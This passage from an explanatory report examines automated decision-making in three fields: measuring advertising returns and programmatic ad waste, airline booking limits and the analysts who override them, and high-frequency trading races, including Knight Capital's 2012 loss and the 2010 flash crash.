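EMARKETER cites an estimate by Basis Technologies that the first two receive more than 91 percent of programmatic display spending, which would leave less than 9 percent for the open exchange. The open exchange's share was about 38 percent in early 2026 among the large advertisers in a benchmark from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body. The two figures cover different sets of advertisers, but by either one, the share of buying that goes through auctions open to everyone is far below the 92 percent that goes through software.

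### Clicks come quickly, but evidence of sales does not

An advertising platform learns about a click almost at once and can use that feedback to adjust its next prediction. But the advertiser is paying for sales that would not have happened without the ad, and clicks don't measure those. Someone who clicks on an ad for shoes may have been about to buy them anyway.

The most reliable way to find out whether an ad increases sales is to withhold it from a random group of people and compare what the two groups buy. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such experiments with US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that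 wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 25 percent might have lost 25 percent of its cost or made a profit of 75 percent.

The returns to advertising are hard to measure because purchases vary so much from person to person. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Customers spend $7 on average over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. If half the price of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25 percent. An experiment with 2 million people would usually detect that increase, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74 percent of the time. Lewis and Rao studied large, established companies and caution that the result may not hold for small firms or new products, where an ad might change sales more noticeably.

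Measuring an ad's effect is even harder without an experiment. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 of profit. The ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 60 times as large as the effect the advertiser is trying to measure. Bidding software creates such differences by design, because it targets people who are likely to buy.

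More data has not solved this. *Close Enough?* (2022), by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, tested whether two statistical methods could recover the results of 663 Facebook experiments without the random control groups. The data included more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes at the end of the buying process, such as purchases, the experiments showed a median increase of 5 percent. The better method gave a median of 24 percent, and the other gave 64 percent.

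The same researchers had more success when they trained a model on the experiments. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), which they revised in April 2026, uses 2,226 experiments at Meta to predict the effects of campaigns that had no control group. The predictions explained 88 percent of the variation in the number of extra sales or other desired actions per dollar. Last-click attribution, the common practice of crediting a sale to a recently clicked ad, explained 19 percent. The gap was smaller in practical decisions, since a manager deciding whether a campaign had been worthwhile would disagree with the experiment 8 to 12 percent of the time using the model and 12 to 20 percent using last clicks.

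Amazon already uses a version of the method. The method still needs regular new experiments, because its accuracy fell when the researchers applied it to advertisers or years missing from the training data. Many advertisers are reluctant to run experiments, which take engineering work and mean withholding ads from possible customers. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) assumes that advertisers will not run one for every campaign.

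Advertisers automated bidding long before anyone could measure the results well, so automation did not require fast feedback about the true outcome. Fast feedback about clicks was enough to keep the software running, and a human reviewer would not have known which ads caused sales either. Not knowing which ads work also leaves firms unsure how much to spend. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, with little evidence of which were right.

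### Fake visitors, unseen ads and fees

A program that buys impressions can buy worthless ones. Some come from invalid traffic, such as bots that load pages. Others appear on made-for-advertising sites, which publish cheaply produced content mainly to carry ads, or in parts of a page that the visitor never sees.

In its 2023 study, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) tracked $123 million of spending by 21 marketers across 35.5 billion impressions. Of each dollar, 36 cents effectively reached consumers. Fees took 29 cents, and the other 35 went to impressions that were fake, out of view, impossible to measure or on made-for-advertising sites.

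The latest figures are better. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.1 percent of spending reached impressions that met the standard, according to ANA (2026). Fees took 27.2 percent, ads out of view 10.1 percent and invalid traffic 0.1 percent. Most of the rest went to impressions that nobody could measure. Real customers probably saw some of those, so the figures do not show that more than half of the money was wasted.

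The improvement has not been steady. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which covers the first quarter, shows that the share had fallen to 36.3 percent at the end of 2025, almost back to its 2023 level. The number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 between those two quarters, so part of the recovery may come from the change in participants. Advertisers who volunteer for such a study are probably more careful than average.

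The very low figure for invalid traffic is hard to reconcile with a Spider Labs forecast, cited by EMARKETER, that ad fraud would cost $41.4 billion worldwide in 2025. The forecast covers a much wider market than ANA's sample. Verification companies can also count only the fraud they detect, so the benchmark includes undetected bots among its successes.

The industry replies that scrutiny is working. TAG (2025), the anti-fraud certification body that helps produce the benchmark, credits the collaboration with recovering $13.6 billion of value for advertisers. TAG is assessing its own programme, but some remedies are concrete. According to AdExchanger, the sell-side platform OpenX has been removing resellers after finding that as many as 72 companies handled a piece of inventory before it reached a buyer. Advertisers can also sometimes recover money they paid for invalid traffic.

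A budget limits the advertiser's losses but not the harm to people whose information is in the bid requests. Geoghegan (2025) explains in *What is Real Time Bidding?* that a request may include a person's location and browsing history, and that losing bidders receive it too. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that the system broadcast such data 178 trillion times a year in the United States and Europe. Data brokers have used the data to profile protesters. A settlement that a US judge approved in March 2026 requires Google to offer a control that strips several identifiers from its bid requests.

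### AI agents that plan and buy campaigns

AI agents are now starting to do the work that people had kept. In October 2025 a group of advertising companies launched the Ad Context Protocol, a common language that lets a buyer's agent find advertising space and create and adjust campaigns. In the first live demonstration, a person approved the purchase, according to MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join*. IAB Tech Lab, the body that maintains OpenRTB, followed in February 2026 with a rival set of standards. In its design, one agent divides the budget, others specialize in channels such as television or mobile apps, and a third group handles research, buying and reporting.

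Most of these systems have little independence so far. Nearly all the deployments surveyed in Rijo's *Explaining agentic AI* (2026) either recommend an action or wait for approval before taking it. X lets agents create campaigns, but each one starts paused. Amazon expanded its Ads Agent in September 2026, according to Shields's *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos* (2026). Spot and Web's *Gli agenti AI entrano nel media buying* (2026) reports a survey by the trade body IAB Europe in which 58 percent of advertising managers expected agent buying to be in operational use or at scale within twelve months. Other reports are less optimistic. MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) found real adoption in July, but also a dispute over standards that had slowed it.

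In one small test, agents took over the transaction, while a human planner wrote the brief and people set the limits. The agency Butler/Till had its agent buy a four-week audio campaign from an agent belonging to the broadcaster iHeartMedia. Brinsa reports that the price per thousand impressions was 42 percent below the client's usual benchmark. The campaign cost less than $10,000 and had no control group, so it shows that the arrangement can work but provides little evidence of how much it would save on a large scale.

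Agents like these choose publishers, negotiate prices and divide budgets, but largely leave bidding for individual impressions to the older software. An agent that misinterprets a brief could commit the whole budget to the wrong publisher, a much bigger mistake than a bad bid, which wastes a fraction of a cent.

Georgia-Pacific has so far declined to let agents buy its advertising because it expects them to inherit the market's existing waste. An agent told to find the lowest price may buy lower-quality impressions. In ANA's figures for the second quarter of 2026, the less successful half of advertisers paid $6.55 per thousand impressions, while the more successful half paid $7.90. Counting only impressions that met the standard, the less successful half paid $13.80 per thousand and the more successful half paid $11.94.

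## Airline seats: automated booking limits and the analysts who adjust them

An airline has up to a year to sell each seat before the plane leaves, and the customers who pay least tend to book first. Families book their holidays early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late, care more about the schedule and are usually spending their employer's money. If the airline sells to whoever asks first, it may fill the plane with cheap tickets and have no seat left for someone who would have paid twice as much. If it holds back too many seats for late bookers, some of them fly empty.

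American Airlines found a way to separate the two groups in 1977, according to INFORMS's *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*. It offered a discount to customers who booked 30 days ahead and stayed over a weekend. These conditions were meant to deter business travellers, who wanted to be home by Friday night, and were unrelated to the cost of carrying the passenger. American then had to decide how many discounted seats to sell on each flight.

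### How many seats to hold back

Ken Littlewood of BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, had published an answer in 1972. As Mak (1992), in *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management*, sets it out, the airline should keep accepting low-fare bookings as long as

low fare > high fare × probability that high-fare demand exceeds the seats held back for it.

The right-hand side is what the airline can expect to earn by keeping the seat for a later customer. Each extra seat it holds back is less likely to sell at the high fare, so the airline should stop holding back seats once the two sides are equal.

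Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the fares are $400 and $160, and the airline expects high-fare demand to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12. Since 160/400 = 0.4, the airline should protect the number of seats that high-fare demand has a 40 percent chance of exceeding. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.253 standard deviations above the mean:

y = 40 + 0.253 × 12 ≈ 43.

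The airline protects 43 seats and sells at most 57 at the low fare of $160. Protecting a 30th seat is worthwhile because it has an 80 percent chance of selling for $400, which gives it an expected value of about $319. A 50th protected seat would have an expected value of $81, so the airline does better to sell it at the low fare.

The calculation depends heavily on the forecast of high-fare demand and does not use demand for cheap seats. If someone at the airline raises the high-fare forecast from 40 to 46, protected seats rise from 43 to 49. Six customers who would have bought a $160 ticket may then find none left, although nobody at the airline has looked at their requests.

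### More fares, connecting flights and empty seats

Littlewood's rule covers only two fares. In the late 1980s Peter Belobaba, then at MIT, extended it to any number of fares with a method named expected marginal seat revenue, or EMSR. In the version called EMSR-b, the airline treats all the fares above a given one as a single fare. It adds up their expected demand, averages their prices, weighted by that demand, and applies Littlewood's rule to the result.

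Suppose the airline adds a $260 fare to the example, with an expected demand of 30 and a standard deviation of 9. To set the limit for the $160 fare, it combines the two higher fares:

- The expected demand is 40 + 30 = 70.
- The standard deviation is √(12² + 9²) = 15.
- The average fare is (40 × $400 + 30 × $260) / 70 = $340.

The fare ratio is now 160/340, or about 0.47, which means protecting 71 seats. The same calculation with $260 and $400 gives 35 seats to protect for the top fare alone.

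| Fare | Seats protected for higher fares | Most seats sold at this fare and below |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0 | 100 |
| $260 | 35 | 65 |
| $160 | 71 | 29 |

These limits are nested, so a customer who pays $400 can have any unsold seat, including one the airline would have sold for $160. American's first system kept two separate stocks of seats, so it could in principle run out of expensive tickets while cheap ones were still available.

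EMSR-b approximates the best booking limits. Other researchers worked out the exact ones, but Mak reports that the difference in revenue is negligible if the airline recalculates its limits from time to time before departure. Airlines still use EMSR, according to INFORMS.

Connecting passengers complicate the problem because they take up a seat on two flights. One solution is to calculate a bid price for each flight, an estimate of what the airline gives up by selling one more seat on it. If the bid prices are $180 on the first flight and $90 on the second, the airline accepts a connecting passenger who pays $300, which is more than the $270 total. If the second flight starts to fill and its bid price rises to $130, the total becomes $310 and the airline refuses the same fare.

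Airlines also sell more tickets than there are seats, because some passengers don't turn up. Holm (1995), in *Airline overbooking performance measurement*, describes this as a trade-off between empty seats and passengers the airline has to turn away and compensate. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and each passenger independently has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the airline sells 105 tickets, it will have too many passengers on about one flight in fifty. If it sells 110, that happens on about one flight in three. Real passengers are less predictable than this, partly because families miss flights together.

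### American's $1.4 billion

American began using its two-fare system in 1982 and completed a fuller version, called DINAMO, in 1988. When a travel agent entered a request in SABRE, American's reservation system, the program checked how many seats remained at that fare and accepted or refused. Each answer was a fully automated decision, and a mistake cost little. An airline loses $240 if it sells a seat for $160 that would have sold for $400, and $160 if it refuses a $160 customer and the seat flies empty.

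*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) reports the airline's own estimate that these systems had brought in $1.4 billion over three years and would bring in more than $500 million a year after that. Yield management was then the usual name for revenue management. The estimate covers overbooking and the handling of connecting passengers as well as discount limits. Overbooking may account for a large part of it, since Robert Phillips's textbook, cited by Airlinologist (2009), puts American's savings from overbooking at $225 million in 1990 alone.

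Mak describes the "revenue opportunity model" American used to measure how well its discount limits worked. After a flight, the airline estimated what it would have earned with no limits on discount tickets, and what it would have earned if it had known demand perfectly in advance. It then calculated what share of the difference it had captured. If a flight would have earned $20,000 without limits and $24,000 with perfect knowledge, and actually earned $22,000, the airline had captured half of the $4,000 opportunity.

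The $1.4 billion figure probably rests on comparisons of this kind, although Mak does not say so and gives the period as 1986 to 1990. If so, there is reason for caution, because the airline had to estimate how many customers it had turned away and because the comparison is with having no limits at all. That is a low standard, since airlines had employed people to set limits by hand.

In an experiment at Western Airlines, Belobaba let an automated system set the booking limits on selected flights and compared them with similar flights on which staff set the limits from experience. The flights with automated limits consistently earned more and flew fuller. This is good evidence that a formula can set booking limits better than people can, at least with the methods those staff used.

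The gain depends on how full the planes are. In Mak's simulations, expected demand was 200 passengers and the airline sold seven classes of ticket. EMSR-b raised revenue by 7.7 percent on a plane with 150 seats, by 3 percent with 170 seats and by almost nothing with 210. Booking limits make no difference when there is room for everyone. FlightGlobal gives 2 to 5 percent as the commonly quoted gain from a basic system.

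### What the analysts change

Airlines have far too many booking limits for staff to approve each one. An airline with 6,000 departures a day that sells seats a year ahead has about 2.2 million flights on sale, each with as many as 26 fare classes. The short wait for an answer does not explain why nobody reviews bookings, because the airline calculates its limits in advance and staff could in principle approve them before they take effect.

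Staff concentrate on the inputs instead. At one airline of roughly this size, people could intervene at almost every step:

- Pricing staff set the fares and their conditions, mostly by hand.
- Software forecasts demand. Analysts can tell it about special events, change how it learns from past bookings or adjust the forecast directly.
- Software calculates bid prices and overbooking limits. Analysts can multiply the bid prices by a factor, set upper and lower bounds on them, or change the overbooking limits.
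- The reservation system accepts or refuses each request, and analysts can overrule it by changing which fares are available.

Airlines tend to hold analysts, rather than the software, responsible for revenue. Yet analysts have no reliable way to learn from their own changes, because nobody sees what a flight would have earned without the change. If an analyst raises a forecast and the flight earns more than usual, the change may have helped, or demand may have been strong anyway.

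The forecasts are based on incomplete data. An airline knows how many people bought the $160 fare before it closed, but not how many more would have bought it. Some of the customers it refused bought a more expensive ticket, and others flew with a competitor. Airlines use statistical methods to estimate this missing demand, much as a bank has to guess how many of the purchases it blocked were legitimate.

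Analysts also can't attend to every flight. FLYR, which sells pricing software to airlines, says they often have no time for flights that leave in 120 to 200 days. Many airlines cover these flights with blanket rules that can stay in place for months without anyone checking whether they work. FLYR has an interest in making the old arrangement look bad, but the numbers make its claim plausible. A rule left unchecked for months is a human decision only in a weak sense, even though an analyst wrote it.

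### Why one airline's analysts inflated their forecasts

The most detailed evidence on how analysts and software work together comes from a large US airline that gave economists its internal data and pricing code on condition of anonymity. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) covers nearly 300,000 of the airline's flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. The data include every booking, every fare change, the demand forecasts, and analysts' adjustments to them.

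Three departments influence the price. Network planning decides where the airline flies and how large the planes are, the pricing department draws up a menu of fares for each route, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. A program combines these inputs to decide how many seats to offer at each fare. Its code had hardly changed in 25 years, and in the published version of their paper (2024), Hortaçsu and colleagues identify its method as expected marginal seat revenue, which Belobaba developed in the 1980s.

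The program makes large simplifications. It divides time into today and everything after today, and doesn't account for the recalculation it will do tomorrow. It treats each flight separately, as if a customer who finds the morning flight too expensive would never consider the afternoon one. It uses no information about competitors' prices. Hortaçsu and colleagues explain that these simplifications tend to make the program undervalue the seats it holds back, and so sell too cheaply.

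The fare menus make this worse. When a plane has plenty of room, the program offers the lowest fare on the menu, whatever it is. In 98 percent of the sample, that fare was so low that, according to the airline's own demand models, the airline could have raised it, carried fewer passengers, and earned more. Demand is inelastic at such fares, meaning that a 1 percent increase in price loses less than 1 percent of customers.

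The analysts knew about the problem. They could not rewrite the program or the menus, but they could change the forecasts. As in the Littlewood example, a higher forecast leads the program to hold back more seats and close the cheap fares sooner. All the analysts inflated their forecasts, usually by scaling up those for several routes at once. The forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15 percent on average, with the excess falling from nearly 25 percent early in the booking period to about 8 percent close to departure. With the inflated forecasts, the airline priced 38 percent of flights in the inelastic range, compared with 98 percent if it had always charged the lowest fare.

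Hortaçsu and colleagues then simulated what would happen if one department corrected its inputs and the others carried on as before. They used the airline's program with their own estimates of demand on 39 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor. When the pricing department removed the fares that looked too low according to demand models that were themselves wrong, revenue fell by 5 percent and the number of seats sold fell by almost a quarter.

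Correcting the forecasts didn't help either, since revenue fell when the analysts inflated them less. Increasing their upward adjustment by more than 50 percent would have raised revenue by less than 1 percent. They may have stopped short of that because the airline also judged them on forecast accuracy.

This makes it very hard to judge an analyst's overrides one at a time. The airline would lose money if analysts stopped making them, but a manager who compared forecasts with actual bookings would conclude that the analysts were wrong on most flights and should stop interfering. Whether an override helps or harms also depends on what other departments do. If the pricing department introduces a $50 sale fare while the forecast is high, the program may allocate it no seats, and the sale never takes place. If pricing adds a fuel surcharge just as analysts raise their forecasts for a busy season,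 the two increases tend to compound.

If an airline replaced the old program with a better one, the inflated forecasts would probably push fares too high, because they make sense only as compensation for the old program's faults. The same problem would arise with software that learns by imitating analysts, a possibility that Tom Bacon, an industry consultant, raises in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*. A model trained on these analysts' decisions would learn to exaggerate demand without learning why they did it.

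### Measuring what analysts add

A fairer test is to divide flights into groups, let analysts work on some and leave the others to the software. *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (Zeni, 2003) describes an experiment US Airways ran to separate the analysts' effect from the software's. The analysts added up to 3 percent to revenue, a large gain compared with the 2 to 5 percent that the industry commonly credits to a basic system. But 3 percent was the best result rather than the typical one, the software of the time was simpler, and the experiment covered only one airline.

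Another test points the other way. Reuters Events' *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance* quotes the airline executive Scott Kirby on an experiment with three groups, in which the airline made "massive" changes to the demand forecasts. The groups' results differed by only 0.2 percent. Kirby attributed this to the airline's big, complicated system. The result fits the simulations by Hortaçsu and colleagues, in which large changes to the forecasts had small effects on revenue because the other inputs stayed the same.

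The two experiments are compatible if analysts are useful mainly because they know which flights to change. Changing every forecast in a group by a large amount tests how sensitive the system is, whereas an analyst might raise the forecast for one flight because a trade fair is coming. Neither result shows that most overrides help. Bacon estimates that each analyst at a large airline could be responsible for $20 million to $40 million of extra earnings a year, by dividing the whole gain from the system among about 50 people. But in *When RM becomes revenue 'mismanagement'*, he warns that routine overrides can quickly wipe out the system's benefits.

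He makes an exception for sharp turning points in demand, because the software generally responds to them too slowly. COVID-19 was the extreme case. When most air travel stopped in 2020, a forecast based on the previous year's bookings would have led an airline to hold back seats for business travellers who were not coming. The empty flights then became part of the booking history, so a system that learned from them would forecast too few passengers once travel recovered.

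Analysts can correct for this by excluding data from the crisis or giving it less weight. PROS's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* recommends this, and the company's software has tools for it. Lufthansa, Korean Air and many other airlines use PROS software to set their booking limits. Deciding which months of past data no longer reflect demand is perhaps a better use of analysts than adjusting single flights, since the software has no data from an earlier pandemic to learn from.

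### AI fare-setting and the argument over personal prices

Newer systems are meant to do some of the analysts' work and to set prices more finely than a menu of fixed fares allows. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors that it was using AI from Fetcherr to set about 3 percent of its domestic fares and aimed to reach 20 percent by the end of the year. Delta's president had earlier compared the system to a "super analyst" who works around the clock.

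Three US senators, Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Delta that month, worried that it would use personal data to work out the most each customer could bear to pay. Delta replied that it had never used individual prices based on personal data and had no plans to. It said the AI worked with aggregated data, such as overall demand for a flight. American's chief executive, Robert Isom, said that using AI in this way could damage customers' trust.

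Delta's description matches how airlines have traditionally set fares. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied did not personalize its prices, even by loyalty status. Two people who looked at the same flight at the same moment would normally see the same fare, but they could pay very different amounts if they booked on different days. Critics objected to that long before anyone was using AI. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* reported that the average full fare had risen from 13.6 cents a mile in 1978 to 21.3 cents, after adjusting for inflation. Airlines defended the practice then too, saying that holding seats back let them offer a business traveller a last-minute place on a busy flight and sell the other seats cheaply.

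Better pricing software could raise some fares even without using personal data. Hortaçsu and colleagues compared the airline's actual prices with those of an ideal system that sets one price per flight, takes account of the airline's other flights and plans ahead. The ideal system would earn the airline 14 percent more. Early fares would fall, so leisure travellers would gain about 8 percent in consumer surplus, the difference between what a ticket is worth to them and what they pay. Business travellers would lose because the last few seats would be much more expensive. The total benefit to passengers and the airline is greater under the old program, with its inflated forecasts, than under the ideal system. The results cover only routes without a nonstop competitor, where an airline has most freedom to raise its prices.

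## High-frequency trading: speed, runaway losses and automatic limits

A high-frequency trading firm may have less than a ten-thousandth of a second to withdraw a price before losing money on it, whereas an airline can recalculate its booking limits overnight.

Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same security throughout the day and earn the difference between the two prices. For a share worth about £10, a firm's program might offer to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and sell 1,000 at £10.01. If one investor sells it 1,000 shares and another buys 1,000 from it, the firm makes 2p a share, or £20, and neither investor has to wait for the other.

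Then news arrives that makes the share worth £10.05. The program has to cancel both offers and quote higher prices. Cancelling the offer to sell at £10.01 is most urgent, because anyone who accepts it gains 4p a share. Other firms' programs have received the same news and are already sending orders to buy. If one of those orders reaches the exchange before the market maker's cancellation, the market maker loses £40, as much as it earns from buying and selling 1,000 shares twice.

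Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay before a message arrives. The news is often just a price change in another market. When S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an index of large American companies, jump in Chicago, programs around the world race to trade everything that usually moves with them.

An exchange's computer handles the messages about each share one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm always comes first, even if several react at the same instant. A market maker racing four equally fast rivals will cancel its quote in time in about one race out of five, and a slow one will almost never manage it. To cover its losses, a market maker might widen its quotes to £9.98 and £10.02, which makes trading more expensive for investors.

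A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light. The average race on the London Stock Exchange lasts 79 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), so about 2,500 races would fit into that fifth of a second. People choose the trading strategy, the width of the quotes and the number of shares the program may hold, but they are too slow to help it decide whether to cancel a quote.

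Estimates of how much trading is high-frequency are old and depend on the definition. CMS's *ESMA* (2014) reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) studied 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013 and put the share at 24 to 43 percent of the value traded, depending on the method. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* repeats that range and gives just over half of trading volume for the United States, which may be an equally old figure. Software handles a much larger share of the market, because slower investors also use programs to carry out their orders. The number of messages is easier to establish. Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*, reports that the New York Stock Exchange has processed more than a trillion messages in a day three times. A trillion messages spread evenly over a normal trading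 session would be about 43 million a second.

### Measuring the races

Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they show who won a race but not who lost. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. The data contained 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies, from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

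Each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money within a second in about 20 percent of races, but there were so many races that the total was large. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the amount they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Someone saving for retirement would hardly notice this, but it is a substantial part of a large fund's trading costs. Without the races, they calculate, trading immediately at the prices on offer would cost 17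 percent less. They estimate the total at stake at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide.

Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They did about 80 percent of the sniping but supplied only 42 percent of the offers that were sniped, so on balance they took money from everyone else.

### Whether investors needed the speed

The trading firms dispute most of this. FIA EPTA, which represents 28 European firms that trade with their own money, replied to an earlier version of the study in *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'"* (2020). It argues that the British total should be about £3.1 million a year rather than £60 million. Most of the difference comes from counting only races in which the market maker tried to cancel its quote, and only those within 50 microseconds. In about 70 percent of the races, the market maker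 never tried to cancel, which the association takes as a sign that the market maker was content to trade at that price.

A slow market maker might also fail to cancel because it hadn't yet seen the news, or knew it had no chance. Aquilina and colleagues found that market makers typically lost money on trades in races and made a modest profit on other trades, whether or not they were among the fastest firms. The price in races was therefore bad for them on average, though some may have been content with it. The time limit matters more. The worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion when Aquilina and colleagues tried limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

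FIA EPTA also objects that the study values each win at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, where nobody can trade. This method probably overstates what the winners keep, though the objection applies less to what the losers lost. The association's objection to the worldwide figure is stronger, because the London exchange handled only about 2.6 percent of global share trading on electronic order books and had changed its systems since 2015. But sniping is not unique to London. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied American stock-index futures in May 2010 and found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices tended to rise in the next and stay higher for at least 20 seconds. They consider this consistent with sniping.

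Both sides agree that electronic trading made trading cheaper. FIA EPTA says average trading costs for investors fell by more than half in ten years. But according to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Replacing the trading floor with computers therefore benefited investors, but there is much less evidence that the later competition over speed did.

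Exchanges could remove most of the reward for being first by holding frequent batch auctions, in which they collect orders for a short interval and match them all at one price. European trading has moved a little in this direction. ESMA (2026) analysed how share trading changed between 2022 and 2025, and Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous trading on public exchanges declined while closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading directly with dealers grew.

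The microsecond deadline is thus largely a result of the exchange's rules, but relaxing it would not bring back human review. The London data contain about 150,000 messages per share per day, or roughly five a second, and a batch auction held several times a second would still be far too fast for a person.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A sniped quote costs a market maker a few pounds, but on 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program repeated a small mistake millions of times. The fullest account is the enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

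Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS carried out other people's trades rather than looking for profitable ones, but it ran as fast as a high-frequency strategy and with as little human review.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

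In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch the new code on, they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

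On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for the new programme for pre-market trading. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router did not get that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes.

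Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which displayed trades after they had happened and could not stop new orders. PMON gave no automatic warnings and didn't show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

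Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to send runaway orders too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. For 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Other investors trading these stocks got better or worse prices as a result.

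The loss comes to about $115 per trade, which is low on Dhar's scale of cost per error. Knight had already had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million, a small sum compared with its main trading loss, to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

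### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router malfunctioned. But the program that set off the flash crash two years earlier followed its instructions, according to the official report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the report at length.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set its selling program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

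A target set as a share of trading volume works well when heavy trading means that there are many willing buyers. In a panic, volume rises because many traders are trying to sell. The program had no price at which to stop selling. If other traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next was about 9,000, and if volume doubled, so did the target.

High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first, and some sold shares at the same time to balance their risk, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price fell its final 6 points in 5 milliseconds when about 400 contracts were sold through stop orders, which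 are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level.

The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price was slightly higher, and it rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, as stop orders triggered sales when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

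Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, although the slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders kept buying and selling but held few contracts at a time. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while 75,000 were for sale. Small holdings limit each firm's losses but leave nobody to absorb a very large sale.

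### Limits that act before a person can

A trading program that keeps buying has no natural stopping point, so the firm and the exchange have to build one. By contrast, a card-issuing bank can lose no more on a purchase than the amount it approves, and an advertiser's bidding stops when the budget runs out.

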